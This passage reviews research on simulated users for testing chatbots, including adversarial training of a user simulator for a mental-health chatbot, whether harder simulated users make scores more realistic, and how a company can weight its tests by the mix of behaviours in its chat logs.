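Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues wrote *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization* (2025). They had access to a large number of conversations with real users, which most of these researchers lacked. They work mainly at Slingshot AI, the company behind a mental-health chatbot called Ash. "Adversarial" in the title refers to a contest between two models during training, and the simulated users are meant to be typical rather than difficult.

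The first model, the *generator*, plays the user. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 160,000 real sessions, giving it each user's background and summaries of earlier sessions. The second model, the *discriminator*, reads a conversation and estimates after every user message the probability p that the user is real. Each message then earns a reward for how much it changed that estimate:

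r = log(p after / (1 − p after)) − log(p before / (1 − p before))

If a message raises p from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward is 1.39. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.97 gives almost as much, 1.28, because the discriminator's p is harder to raise when it is already near 1. A message that lowers p from 0.5 to 0.2 gets a reward of −1.39.

The generator writes eight alternatives for each of the messages with the highest and lowest rewards. The researchers pair the best alternative with the worst and train the generator to prefer the best. They then train a new discriminator on the improved generator and repeat the process, for three rounds in total.

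The test ran simulated users against 14 versions of the chatbot. GPT-5 checked both the real and the simulated sessions for problems such as invented facts, unclear wording or replies that dismissed the user's feelings. It found problems in 3.02% of the chatbot's messages to real users. With simulated users who had only a prompt, the rate was between 0.98% and 2.54%, so tests with them missed some of the chatbot's faults. With trained simulated users, it was between 3.07% and 3.31%.

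The table shows how well each simulated user predicted which versions had the most problems, and how far the mix of problems differed from the real one (0 would be identical):

| Simulated user | Correlation with real problem rates | Difference in the mix of problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.484 | 1.566 |
| Llama, prompt only | 0.629 | 0.542 |
| Llama, trained on real sessions | 0.528 | 0.671 |
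| After round 1 | 0.685 | 0.630 |
| After round 2 | 0.818 | 0.318 |
| After round 3 | 0.781 | 0.148 |

Training on real sessions corrected the overall rate of problems but didn't by itself improve the ranking of the chatbots. Only the later rounds did both. The correlations are imprecise because there were only 14 chatbots, and each figure comes from a single training run. But when the company recently tested three models on real users in a live trial, each model changed in the same direction as in the simulation.

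Zhu and colleagues' description of the final discriminators as close to guessing is true only at the start of a conversation. In the later rounds, the discriminators were still correct about three-quarters of the time overall, and nearly nine times in ten by the 25th turn. So the simulated users were useful for predicting failures but fairly easy to tell from people. It is just as possible for a simulated user to be undetectable but useless for predicting failures.

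### Do harder users correct the score?

One side in this dispute holds that cooperative simulated users make agents look better than they are, and that harder ones correct the error. The first claim is well supported. The τ-bench agent scored higher with most models playing the user than it did with people. Takanobu and colleagues had found the same with an older kind of simulated user, and the medical results point the same way. *ChatBench* (2025) adds further support by comparing people who answer questions with an AI system's help to a simulated user doing the same. Before it was trained on human conversations, the simulated user got far too many questions right every time because it didn't make the mistakes people make.

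There is much less evidence that making simulated users difficult brings scores closer to people's. A difficult user lowers the score, but may lower it too far. If people complete 64% of tasks and a cooperative simulated user completes 78%, a difficult one that completes 50% is just as far off. Shim and colleagues and He and colleagues had people judge how realistic or intense their difficult users seemed, but neither group had people attempt the tasks. Researchers did check two prompts against people's results. The prompt for a more human user gave a worse match, and the prompt for a less polite user gave a mixed one. Training simulated users on real conversations has worked better.

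Critics argue that exaggerated simulated users cause failures no real customer would cause. The serious mistakes that Xie and colleagues found in 28% of τ-Trait conversations support this, as does StressSim's customer with the chef's knife. But intuition doesn't reliably predict what customers do. Most people wouldn't expect somebody with a dangerous headache to leave out half the symptoms, but participants in the medical study regularly did things like that.

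Checks for goal alignment make this harder to settle. Shim et al. and Sharma et al. discard conversations in which the user never gave a necessary fact, which avoids penalizing the agent for the user's omission. But human users caused most of the failures in their conversations in the shopping study, so these checks probably exclude some of the most common kinds of failure in real conversations. The remaining scores are useful for finding an agent's own mistakes, but not for predicting how many customers will succeed.

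### Using a company's own conversations

To work out typical performance, a company needs to know what share of its customers behave in each way, and it can count this in its chat records. Suppose it samples 1,000 restaurant conversations and tests its agent with simulated users of each kind:

| Behaviour | Share of real conversations | Agent's success with simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 90% |
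| Very short messages | 20% | 80% |
| Angry | 8% | 75% |
| Switches tasks without saying so | 2% | 30% |

A plain average of the four success rates is 69%, but the weighted average is 85.6%. The weights also help a company decide what to fix first. Raising the agent's success rate with task-switchers to 90% would add 1.2 points to the weighted average, and doing the same for people who write short messages would add 2. The company might still start with task-switchers if those failures lead to cancelled bookings, since the average treats every failure as equally bad.

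The weights correct only the mix of behaviours, so the 75% will still be wrong if the simulated angry customer is nothing like a real one. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) suggests one way to look for such differences. It groups real and simulated users by what they do, not just by their choice of words, and compares the sizes of the groups. If 5% of real customers fall into a group with hardly any simulated ones, the simulation is largely missing that kind of customer.

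Chat records also reflect the old agent's behaviour, a problem that Tennenholtz and colleagues illustrated with their simulated shopper. If the old agent often booked the wrong day, a simulated user built from the records may still complain when a new agent books the right one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested for this fault, among nine others. Developers can avoid it by calculating separate complaint rates for wrong and correct bookings and giving the simulated user both.

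Some of the records should be kept out of the design entirely and used only for testing. *ChatBench* trained a simulated user on conversations about 237 questions and tested it on 159 others. The simulated user came closer to people's accuracy on the new questions, so it had learned more than its training conversations.

Testers still need people to confirm the failures that a search finds. They can give each person the same goal and agent that the simulated user had, and let them write in their own words. If the failure depends on something late in the conversation, the person could take over from a copy saved just before that point. Dou and colleagues paid $5.33 per human tutoring conversation, so 30 attempts would cost about $160 at that price. If none of the 30 people triggers the failure, it could still affect up to about one customer in ten. The tester could then stop calling the failure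 typical, but would not have enough evidence to ignore it if it involves cancelling somebody's booking.
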